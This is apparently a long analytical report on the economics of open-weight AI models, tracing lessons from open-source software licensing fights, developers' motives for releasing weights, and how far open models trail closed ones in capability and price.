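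The European Commission opened a detailed review of Oracle's purchase of Sun in September 2009 and objected two months later that Sun's MySQL was an important source of competition for Oracle. In December, Oracle promised to keep releasing MySQL under the GPL for five years and to spend more on its development in each of the next three years than Sun had. The Commission approved the purchase in January 2010, partly because it believed that PostgreSQL, another free database, could replace some of MySQL's competition and that developers could fork MySQL. Michael Widenius, one of MySQL's creators, had already begun a fork called MariaDB.

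Free databases did not visibly reduce Oracle's annual revenue, which rose from about $10 billion in 2004 to $23 billion in 2009, while MySQL was spreading, although Oracle also bought several large companies in those years. Many of MySQL's users were websites that would never have paid Oracle's prices. The Commission was concerned about the part of the market where the two did compete, and total revenue does not show how much more Oracle could have charged there without a free alternative.

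PostgreSQL grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, and no single company owns it. Sun's managers thought this was a weakness. In March 2008 emails from the US Supreme Court file, Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, wrote that PostgreSQL's licence seemed to produce many small companies "but no center of mass". Mårten Mickos, who ran Sun's database business, replied with a list of companies that had tried to build a business on PostgreSQL. The lack of an owner turned out to benefit users, because nobody could later restrict the main version. By 2023 more programmers reported using PostgreSQL than MySQL in Stack Overflow's large annual survey.

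Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, captured much of the value of both databases. Amazon began selling a hosted version of MySQL in October 2009, in the middle of the Commission's review, and added PostgreSQL in 2013. A hosted version saves customers the work of installing, backing up and repairing a database. Amazon owned the computers and already had the customers, so it could charge for a database it got for free. Mickos had described this pattern at Google in 2008, writing that it takes the code of millions of programmers without paying, adds "some magic of their own" and sells advertising on the result.

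### Taking the gift back

Three companies with successful free databases later tried to stop cloud providers from doing this. The databases were MongoDB, which stores records that don't fit neatly into tables; Elasticsearch, which searches large collections of documents; and Redis, which keeps data in a computer's working memory so programs can reach it quickly.

| Product | Owner restricts the licence | Rivals' response | Owner offers an open licence again |
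|---|---|---|---|
| **MongoDB** | 2018 | Amazon builds a substitute that accepts MongoDB's commands (2019) | Not by the end of 2025 |
| **Elasticsearch** | 2021 | Amazon leads a fork, OpenSearch (2021) | 2024 |
| **Redis** | 2024 | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others back a fork, Valkey (2024) | 2025 |

MongoDB wrote a new licence that requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the code of all the software that runs the service. No large cloud provider was likely to agree to that. Redis and Elastic, which owns Elasticsearch, adopted the same licence, each alongside another that barred competing hosted services. Existing versions kept their old licences, so rivals could build on the last open version. Valkey, which was built on the last open version of Redis, was announced eight days after Redis changed its licence.

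Elastic's dispute began earlier, over the features it had kept closed. Its core program was free, but companies had to pay for features that large users needed, including all the security functions. *Laws of Tech* recounts that Amazon, Netflix and Expedia announced a free distribution of Elasticsearch in March 2019 to avoid that arrangement. After Elastic restricted the core program too, Amazon forked it completely.

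Each of the three companies owned the best-known product of its kind when it restricted its licence, so none was trailing. This fits the prediction that companies become more reluctant to give a product away once they have caught up. But their immediate complaint was that Amazon, a much larger company, was earning the money from hosting, the complement to their products. Hosting was the scarce product, and Amazon was better at selling it than they were.

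The forks lowered prices. Amazon priced its hosted Valkey at least 20% below its hosted Redis. When Redis reopened its code, its chief executive said the restriction had achieved its aim, because Amazon and Google now had to maintain their own version, but had damaged relations with the programmers who used Redis. MongoDB did better by staying restricted. Its annual revenue grew from less than $300 million around the time it changed its licence to about $2 billion in the year to January 2025, and most of that came from its own hosted service. Its earlier licence may have helped, because it already required anyone who offered a modified version over a network to publish the changes, whereas the old licences of Redis and Elasticsearch let Amazon do almost anything with their code.

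One of the splits hurt compatibility. In 2021 Elastic changed the software that connects applications to its database so that it would not work with OpenSearch. Security held up better, at least for Redis. In October 2025 Redis and Valkey both released fixes for a critical flaw that had been in their shared code for about 13 years. The developers of both products had a reason to cooperate, as did their users to install the fix.

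### Owning something scarce

IBM's support for Linux is the clearest success among the older cases. IBM did not lead in operating systems for ordinary servers, where Sun and Microsoft were strong, but it had expert staff, long relationships with large companies and a range of hardware and software to sell them. In early 2002, an IBM executive said the company had already recovered most of the roughly $1 billion it had put into Linux in 2001. Some of the value went to Red Hat, which built its business on supporting Linux and which IBM bought for about $34 billion in 2019.

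Sun lost business because of that change. It sold expensive servers with its own operating system, and customers found that Linux on cheap standard computers could do much of the same work. Sun's annual revenue fell from about $18 billion in 2001 to $11 billion in 2009. Part of the fall came from the collapse of internet companies after 2000, many of which had been Sun's customers.

Linux also kept a common core. Its license, the GPL, requires companies that distribute a modified version to publish their changes. A company that keeps its changes separate must adapt them to every new release, so it has a reason to get them into the main version. A small group of maintainers decides which changes go in.

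Netscape gave away its browser to sell the server software that websites needed, according to Joel on Software. It led at first and found that companies would pay for the browser. Microsoft then gave its own browser to everyone, including companies, and cut off that income. Both firms gave away a browser, but Microsoft owned Windows, which nearly every customer needed, while Netscape's servers had plenty of competitors. AOL, which bought Netscape, eventually dropped the server software.

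Netscape's decision to publish its code may still have helped everyone else. The programmer Eric Raymond, quoted in *Laws of Tech*, judged that it had kept Microsoft from taking control of the web's common formats. Giving a product away can therefore preserve a common standard even as it ruins the company that does it. Most of the value went to websites. Jon Mittelhauser, one of Netscape's first engineers, later said that neither Netscape nor Microsoft had seen that the sites mattered more than the browser.

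Java was popular but earned Sun too little. Gosling recalled that when Sun and Google discussed using Java for Android, Sun wanted Google to pay towards its engineering costs, but they never agreed on terms. Google used parts of Java anyway. Oracle sued after buying Sun, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying was fair use. Although Sun owned the standard, Java had become less uniform on phones even before Android became popular. A Sun presentation from March 2009 listed different versions of the language and incompatible security models among Sun's own products.

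### Where AI differs from software

Stability AI repeated Netscape's mistake with AI models. It funded the development of the Stable Diffusion image generators and published them, but few customers wanted its own hosted service. According to *Laws of Tech*, the gains went to specialised competitors, cloud providers and hobbyists. Companies that give away AI models therefore also seem to need to own something scarce, although other parts of the comparison with earlier software fail.

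The first difference is that an AI model costs more to keep current. A few companies could keep Valkey going because the program already worked and needed only gradual changes. When the frontier is moving quickly, an AI model falls behind within months, and replacing it usually takes another expensive training run. Copying a free model doesn't give anyone the means to make the next one. The threat of a fork, which helped to bring Redis back to an open licence, is therefore much weaker against an AI developer that decides to close its models. For the same reason, the supply of free models near the frontier depends on some sponsor paying for each new generation.

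Outsiders also can't contribute to open-weight models as easily as they can to Linux. A programmer can find a faulty line of Linux, correct it and send the correction to the maintainers, who can read it before they accept it. Nobody can review a change to billions of numbers that way. Outsiders can train a published model further, but separate changes to the same weights may interfere with one another, and the developer's next model may not start from those weights. Outsiders can still contribute ideas, data and tools for running models, but the theory that users help a free product improve faster, which economists developed with Linux in mind, fits open-weight models poorly.

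The most important difference for safety is that developers cannot recall or patch released weights. Software has a milder version of this problem, since old copies of Android and Redis remain in use. But the owner of a vulnerable phone usually wants the patch, because the flaw puts them at risk. Someone planning a cyberattack with a released model can remove many of its safeguards and has no reason to switch to a safer one. Google could impose security rules on phone makers because they needed its app store, but someone who has downloaded a model and has a computer that can run it needs nothing more from the developer.

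## Who releases open-weight models, and is undercutting the leaders the aim?

Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba release open-weight models but earn nearly all their money from other products. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also release open-weight models, though they sell little besides AI. Commoditizing a complement is therefore an easy explanation for the first group's releases but a strained one for the second group's, which include the strongest open models of late 2026.

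### What the releasers sell

Meta, which sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram, began publishing its Llama models in 2023. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's, because selling access to models was not Meta's business. He also recalled how Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. Google had a similar fear when it bought Android. A court filing that became public in 2025 showed that Meta also took a share of revenue from companies that hosted Llama.

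Nvidia sells the chips on which most developers train and run their models, and publishes a family of free models called Nemotron. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Nvidia doesn't need the leaders to fail, because they are among its largest customers. But some of its customers, such as Google and Amazon, also design their own chips, and a market with many model developers would leave Nvidia less dependent on a few big buyers. That motive is an inference. Nvidia publicly argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models they can inspect and run themselves.

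Alibaba runs online shops and China's largest cloud business. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in 2025 that free models spread the use of AI and so create demand for the computers that Alibaba rents out, which matches the theory of complements. But someone who downloads Alibaba's Qwen models can run them on Amazon's computers instead, so the added demand doesn't necessarily go to Alibaba.

The smaller Chinese developers have less to sell alongside their models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and charges low prices for access to its models. Moonshot sells subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot and charges other companies to use its models in their software. Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua University in Beijing, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its prospectus, about 85% of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers. A free model works as an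 advertisement for that business, much as Linux did for Red Hat. The French developer Mistral does similar work for European companies and governments that want to keep control of their data.

Some leading developers also release open-weight models, but these are weaker than the ones they sell. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, two days before it launched the much stronger and closed GPT-5. That January, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. Google publishes its small Gemma models and keeps its flagship Gemini models closed. A leader that gives away a small model loses few sales and makes it harder for trailing developers to charge for similar models.

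### Six explanations

Companies might publish their models for at least six reasons. The reasons can overlap, but each implies something different about who publishes and when they stop.

| Explanation | Who should publish | When they should stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Commoditizing a complement** | Companies that earn their money elsewhere | When selling the model would earn more |
| **Users and trust abroad** | Developers whose foreign customers won't send them data | When customers trust the developer's own service |
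| **Scarce chips** | Developers with more customers than they can serve | When they have enough chips |
| **Recruiting and reputation** | Little-known developers that need researchers | When they are well known |
| **National policy** | Most developers in one country | When the government changes its mind |
| **Belief in openness** | Developers that stay open even at a cost | Rarely, and not for commercial reasons |

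Legal relief might be a seventh reason, since the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties. But the exemption does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, so it gives developers little reason to publish a very capable model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly, that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that publishing earned it respect and attracted talented people. He described openness as more a cultural matter than a commercial one. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had started a price war among Chinese developers by charging very little for its V2 model. Liang said DeepSeek hadn't meant to start one and had set the price by working out its costs and adding a small margin. He had an interest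 in sounding high-minded, but he gave the interview before DeepSeek was famous outside China, and the company has kept publishing its main models since.

Reputation also mattered to Moonshot, which had kept its flagship models closed until it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. One of its engineers, Justin Wong, wrote on his blog that the first reason for releasing the weights was for the company to make a name for itself, because a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention. He also mentioned that outside programmers could help.

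The evidence about scarce chips is more circumstantial. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for access in February 2025 because it lacked the servers to meet demand. When Kimi K2 ran slowly after its release, Moonshot told users that they could get the same model from other providers. Publishing a model lets companies with more chips serve it, but doesn't by itself earn the developer anything. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reported that newer licences from several prominent developers require large companies to sign a separate agreement, so that the developers can collect a share of the revenue when others resell access.

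Publishing the weights also wins over some customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company, but some distrust remains. Lambert found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first.

None of these executives said that reducing OpenAI's or Anthropic's profits was a reason to release their models. Zuckerberg came closest, but he wrote about avoiding dependence on closed developers. Cheap and plentiful models would achieve that whether or not the leaders' profits fell.

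### How Meta closed its models and partly reopened them

A developer can claim any motive, so its behaviour is a better test than its statements. The release condition predicts that a laggard will close its models as it catches up or begins to sell them.

Meta has done roughly that. In July 2025, during an expensive overhaul of its AI research, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published. The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced an upgrade that July, along with an API, a service through which other companies' software can use the model. Meta was still behind the leaders, but it was becoming a seller of AI.

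Meta then partly reversed itself. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing some open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In September Meta released version 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish its weights. In mid-October it introduced Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert ranked behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

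Meta finally released the promised weights on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. Lambert thought they were probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company would not publish its strongest model but would keep releasing good open ones, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home, 2026).

A developer can choose how long to wait before publishing a model. Zuckerberg wrote in August that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" in AI, because rivals copy innovations so quickly. If he is right, a model loses most of its sales value, and most of its value to competitors, within months. Meta can charge for its newest model while it is scarce, then publish it once a better one has replaced it. The older model can still take routine work from the leaders' cheaper products.

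The licence also restricts how the model can be used. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert, any company that deploys it needs a separate licence if it earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business. The terms cover the model's outputs too, so it is legally unclear whether others may train on them. Lambert expects many users to ignore the conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

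Commercial interest may not be the whole explanation. Zuckerberg had cited safety as a reason for caution in 2025, and Meta says it trained the open version to be more robust against misuse. His August essay also suggests the pause had a simpler reason, that the new research group had only just started work. But neither reason explains the revenue threshold.

Meta has meanwhile begun to undercut the leaders by selling a cheaper model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), published on 9 November, presents a small model called Muse Ember as matching the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. A company that can afford to sell cheaply can put pressure on its rivals' prices without releasing model weights.

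### Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral

In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September. It has long published many smaller models while selling access to the largest, so the Qwen4-Max launch is little evidence for the prediction that trailing developers stop releasing weights once they catch up. The long-standing policy still fits the commoditization theory, because Alibaba charges for the models that customers will pay most for and uses the others to bring people to its cloud.

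Moonshot is the hardest case for the theory. It has no large business beside its models, so it should have been among the first to stop publishing them, but it has continued. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model's performance alarmed Silicon Valley enough to prompt the industry letter eight days later. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. In October Lambert still placed K3 ahead of Muse Spark Open. Moonshot launched a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights 12 days later, on 4 November. By early December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

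Competition among the open developers may explain this. Suppose that buyers value the leader's model at 10, Moonshot's at 9 and another company's free model at 8.5. If Moonshot closes its model, no buyer will pay it more than 0.5 above the running cost, and the leader can take away even that by cutting its price. A developer therefore gives up little by publishing unless it is well ahead of the other free models, however close it is to the leader. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, described the market for open models as brutally competitive, with only the most successful ones getting any adoption. In that market, a closed model from a little-known company might go unnoticed. Fees from large resellers also reduce the revenue that Moonshot loses by publishing.

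Mistral's record fits the prediction better. In February 2024, when it advertised Mistral Large as second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 among models available through an API, it kept the weights closed. It released the weights of the next version for research use only. In December 2025, when it was well behind the leaders, it released Mistral Large 3 under a licence that allows anyone to use it commercially. By mid-October 2026, it had announced Mistral Large 4 but not released the weights.

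The condition works better as a rule about individual models than as a prediction that whole companies will switch from open to closed when they reach the frontier. Companies hold back the models they can sell for a good price and publish those that are old, small or facing strong free competition. The prediction about whole companies has not had a real test, because no open developer has yet taken a clear lead over every closed one.

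### The July 2026 letter

The open-weights letter of 24 July shows who expects to gain from free models. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies among its first signers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Willison reports that it had 235 signers by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering sanctions at the time against Chinese developers it accused of copying American models.

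Most of the signers sell something that people use with an AI model, or buy AI themselves:

- **Chips and computers:** Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell.
- **Cloud services:** Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, along with specialists in running open models such as Together AI and Fireworks AI.
- **Software and other products that use AI:** Palantir, Salesforce's rival ServiceNow, Spotify, Uber and Siemens.
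- **Investment:** Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which fund start-ups that would otherwise pay the leaders for access.
- **Models:** Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Reflection, none of which led the field.

Elastic and Redis also signed, despite having once restricted their own free databases.

Microsoft and the other signers argued that open weights let organisations avoid "paying frontier-model prices for every task" and save the most capable models for problems that need them. They expected more competition among model developers and among makers of chips, cloud services and applications. They also said customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signers asked the government for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and for shared datasets and testing tools. They urged it not to restrict open models prematurely. They defended distillation,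 the training of one model on another's outputs, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

The companies did not say they wanted to reduce the leaders' profits. But a customer who moves routine work to a cheaper model stops paying the leader for it, and the signers presented that as a benefit. Axios observed that if open models succeeded, AI would become more like a commodity, and that this could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

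Google and OpenAI signed anyway over the following weekend. Google has a large cloud business, so it gains from selling computing power even when customers choose someone else's model. OpenAI's reasons are less clear. Yang Chen, writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that Altman wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said having more models and more use was good. Signing also required little, since the letter committed nobody to publishing a model. Refusing would have exposed OpenAI to the accusation Anthropic faced when it stayed out, that it was using safety to protect its business. Another possible reason, according to Axios, is that restrictions on open models could make AI more expensive, slow its adoption and hurt the leaders too.

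The letter is therefore good evidence of an industry-wide interest in cheap models, but only weak evidence of any one company's motives. A company that supports others' right to publish models may not intend to publish its own best ones.

### Does China have a plan?

Chinese developers dominate open-weight AI. Lambert wrote in October 2026 that without Muse Spark Open and a first model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Some observers think this is a national strategy to destroy American developers' profits, just as cheap exports have hurt foreign manufacturers in other industries.

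Chinese government policy favours openness. The five-year plan of 2021 endorsed open-source technology, and in August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for open-source AI communities with international influence as part of its "AI Plus" programme. Free models could make foreign companies and governments rely on Chinese technology, and reduce China's dependence on American services. Chinese developers also build openly on one another's work. Lambert thinks their close ties to universities help new methods spread faster than in Silicon Valley.

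The order of events is evidence against a master plan by the Chinese government. Alibaba published its first Qwen models in 2023, and DeepSeek chose to release its models openly before its success drew the attention of China's leaders. In 2024 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued publicly that closed models were better. Baidu changed course only after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 and published its Ernie 4.5 models that June. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept its flagship models closed throughout 2025. Companies under the same government made opposite choices, and some later copied their most successful competitor, so officials seem to have supported a practice that was already working.

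Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) gives a commercial explanation for the Chinese developers' open releases. They need to show that they are keeping up with the frontier in order to raise money and attract users, and a free model with good scores does this quickly. This would also explain why they publish so soon after training. It does not rule out state influence. The government could discourage publication if it decided the models were too useful to rivals or too dangerous, and it could pay for publication if private money ran out. Evidence of a state plan would be subsidies that depend on releasing weights, or a company that keeps releasing them on official orders when it would rather sell its models. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is evidence against such a plan.

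Alibaba's use of free models to sell cloud services can fairly be called a deliberate strategy, as can Meta's attempt in 2024 to avoid depending on a closed supplier. Nvidia has an equally clear commercial interest in releasing models, although the reasons it gives are different. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also publish deliberately, but mostly to win customers, researchers and investors. Pushing down the leaders' prices looks like a side effect, though the Chinese developers have no reason to regret it.

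The leaders' customers need only one good free model, whatever the motive for releasing it, so a single developer can hold down prices even if Meta and Alibaba keep their best work closed. Motives matter more for how long developers will keep releasing models. Companies that publish them to sell chips or cloud services can treat training as a cost of their main business, whereas a start-up has to keep persuading investors to pay for the next model. In May 2026, Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money as soon as later that year, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months afterwards.

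## How close are open-weight models to the frontier, and have they driven prices down?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about as capable as the best closed model on sale to the public three months earlier. The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply since 2023. But customers still pay a large premium for the newest closed models, and Anthropic's sales grew enormously while free models were only a few months behind.

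### How to measure a gap in months

Analysts can measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched the best open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which scores old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had since scored 368, which put the best open model 31 points behind.

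The gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, and it then grew by one day every day. If an open developer publishes a model every four months, and each one is two months behind when it appears, the gap grows from two months to six before the next release cuts it back to two, and it averages four. One analyst could therefore report the two-month gap at release and another the four-month average, and both would be right.

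Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids this problem by calculating the gap for every day in a period and averaging the results. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, standard tests for AI models. *How far behind are open models*, a study of 17 benchmarks, divides each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures how long open models took to reach each step after closed models had. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrowed a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

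Two studies look only at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attempt simulated cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity.

| Source | Period or date | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 months |
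| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Five fields, some private tests | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | About May 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | About May 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |

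### Why the estimates differ

Open models do better on public tests than on private ones. By DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model matched closed models released about two months before it, whereas CAISI judged it to be eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 96% on one set of maths contest problems, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

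Developers can inflate a model's score on a public test by training it on similar problems or by failing to remove the test's answers from its training data. *How far behind are open models* suggests that open developers probably do some of both, and that the gap on real work may be even larger than the gap on tests. Private tests, however, can exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, may also have raised the closed models' scores.

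Epoch AI's estimate of the lag also depends on how it treats ties. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to score higher would raise the 2026 estimate from four months to six.

Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided language models into three eras and found that open models caught up about twice as fast in each new one. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the AI agent era. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The halving trend rests on only three eras and on a judgement about which model began each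 one. If the third era is counted from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead, catching up took six months. The evidence better supports a gap of several months that widens and narrows than one that is steadily closing.

In hacking, the gap between open and closed models had narrowed but may already be widening again. AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older, but on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, it only matched one nearly seven months older. Those closed models dated from February 2026 or earlier, and closed models have since improved quickly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models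 broke into a better-defended network in every completed run, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

All these estimates measure past gaps, because analysts can time a gap only after open models have closed it. Someone preparing for the day when anyone can download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra needs to know how long the current gap will last. The length of past gaps is a reasonable guess, but it will be too short if the leading developers have just made an unusually large jump.

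### Four gaps that people confuse

The gap between open and closed models can differ from the gap between China and the United States, though people often treat them as the same because the best Chinese models have mostly been open and the best American ones closed. Raschka found that Ergo, an Amazon model that led American open-weight models in early December, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba says, it has narrowed the gap between the two countries but not the one between open and closed models.

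The gap between the leading closed developers is much smaller than either. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's index with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which came out only six weeks before Argon. A leader worried about losing first place therefore has closer rivals than Moonshot.

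The gap between public and internal models is the hardest to observe, and this difficulty will also matter for checking whether developers keep an agreement. The gap exists because developers finish models before they release them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before its release. They also estimate that Anthropic released Fable 114 days after it finished training its Mythos model, assuming the training ended in mid-February 2026.

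To compare what two developers can do internally, an analyst has to add the leader's delay to the public gap and subtract the laggard's:

internal gap = public gap + leader's delay − laggard's delay

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 114 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had finished its model only on the day it launched, 12 days before publishing the weights, Moonshot would have reached that level of ability 166 days after Anthropic, or about five and a half months.

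The public gap can therefore shrink while the internal gap grows. Suppose a leader releases each model two months after finishing it, an open developer publishes its models at once, and the public gap is six months. The internal gap is then eight months. If the leader becomes more cautious and waits seven months, and the public gap falls to three, analysts will report that the gap has halved, but the internal gap will have grown to ten months. If the leader stopped releasing models altogether, open models could catch up with the public frontier while the leader continued its research privately.

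### How laggards stay close

Copying an advance is usually cheaper than discovering it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance, rivals work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could solve much harder problems by reasoning at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which reasons in a similar way.

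Distillation makes copying faster. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already paid to find methods that work, so the copier needs less computing power and fewer human experts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of Chinese models' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. The committee was arguing for penalties on such extraction, so it had a reason to emphasise copying over the Chinese developers' own research.

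Distillation transfers only what appears in the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at developing cyberattacks. That would make sense if the leaders' models refused to answer many hacking questions, leaving few answers to copy. Distillation also can't begin until the copier has access to the stronger model, so when a leader keeps its best model internal, rivals can neither use it nor distill it.

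Published weights offer another shortcut, because a developer can train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. Nous Research, for example, made Hermes 2 Theta from Meta's Llama 3, according to Epoch AI's data.

These shortcuts partly make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. But developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and named American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

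The leaders may also gain an advantage that is harder to copy. Interconnects predicts that they will train models continuously on user feedback, which a developer can't do when other companies run its model and keep the feedback. It describes this as the first clear technical area where closed developers could dominate.

### Who catches up when weights are free?

Publishing a model's weights helps developers who are behind the publisher much more than it helps the leader's closest rivals. Suppose four developers have models that score 100, 95, 80 and 60, and the one with 80 publishes its weights. The developer with 60 can now start from 80, while the top two gain little from a model worse than their own. The gap between first and last falls from 40 to 20, but the gap between first and second stays at 5.

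In October, Google was closest behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and it already had a better model than any open one. It could still learn from methods that open developers describe, but so could Anthropic and OpenAI.

Access to a model's weights also doesn't let a company train a better model. Amazon released Ergo four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download, yet Ergo was weaker. This is only one case, and Amazon may have had legal or political reasons not to build on a Chinese model.

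Epoch AI's average for the gap between open and closed models rose from three months to four as more companies published good models. Open developers learn from one another, which might narrow the gap over time, but if that effect were strong, the gap should have shrunk. The figures don't rule out an effect, because nobody can observe how large the gap would have been if every developer had kept its models closed. But they suggest that laggards stay close more by copying from closed models, which would continue even if nobody published weights.

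### Old abilities are cheap, new ones are not

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) tracked the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That price fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or by half every seven or eight months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but the price lists it used are public.

Open release can't explain most of that fall. Even if GPT-4 first sold for five times what it cost to run, and competition from free models has since eliminated the whole margin, that would only cut the price to a fifth. Running costs would still have to fall twelvefold to explain the rest, through better chips, more efficient software and smaller models that do the same work. OpenAI was also cutting its costs before free models caught up. Cloutier and colleagues note that it built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4,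 and no open model matched GPT-4o until December 2024.

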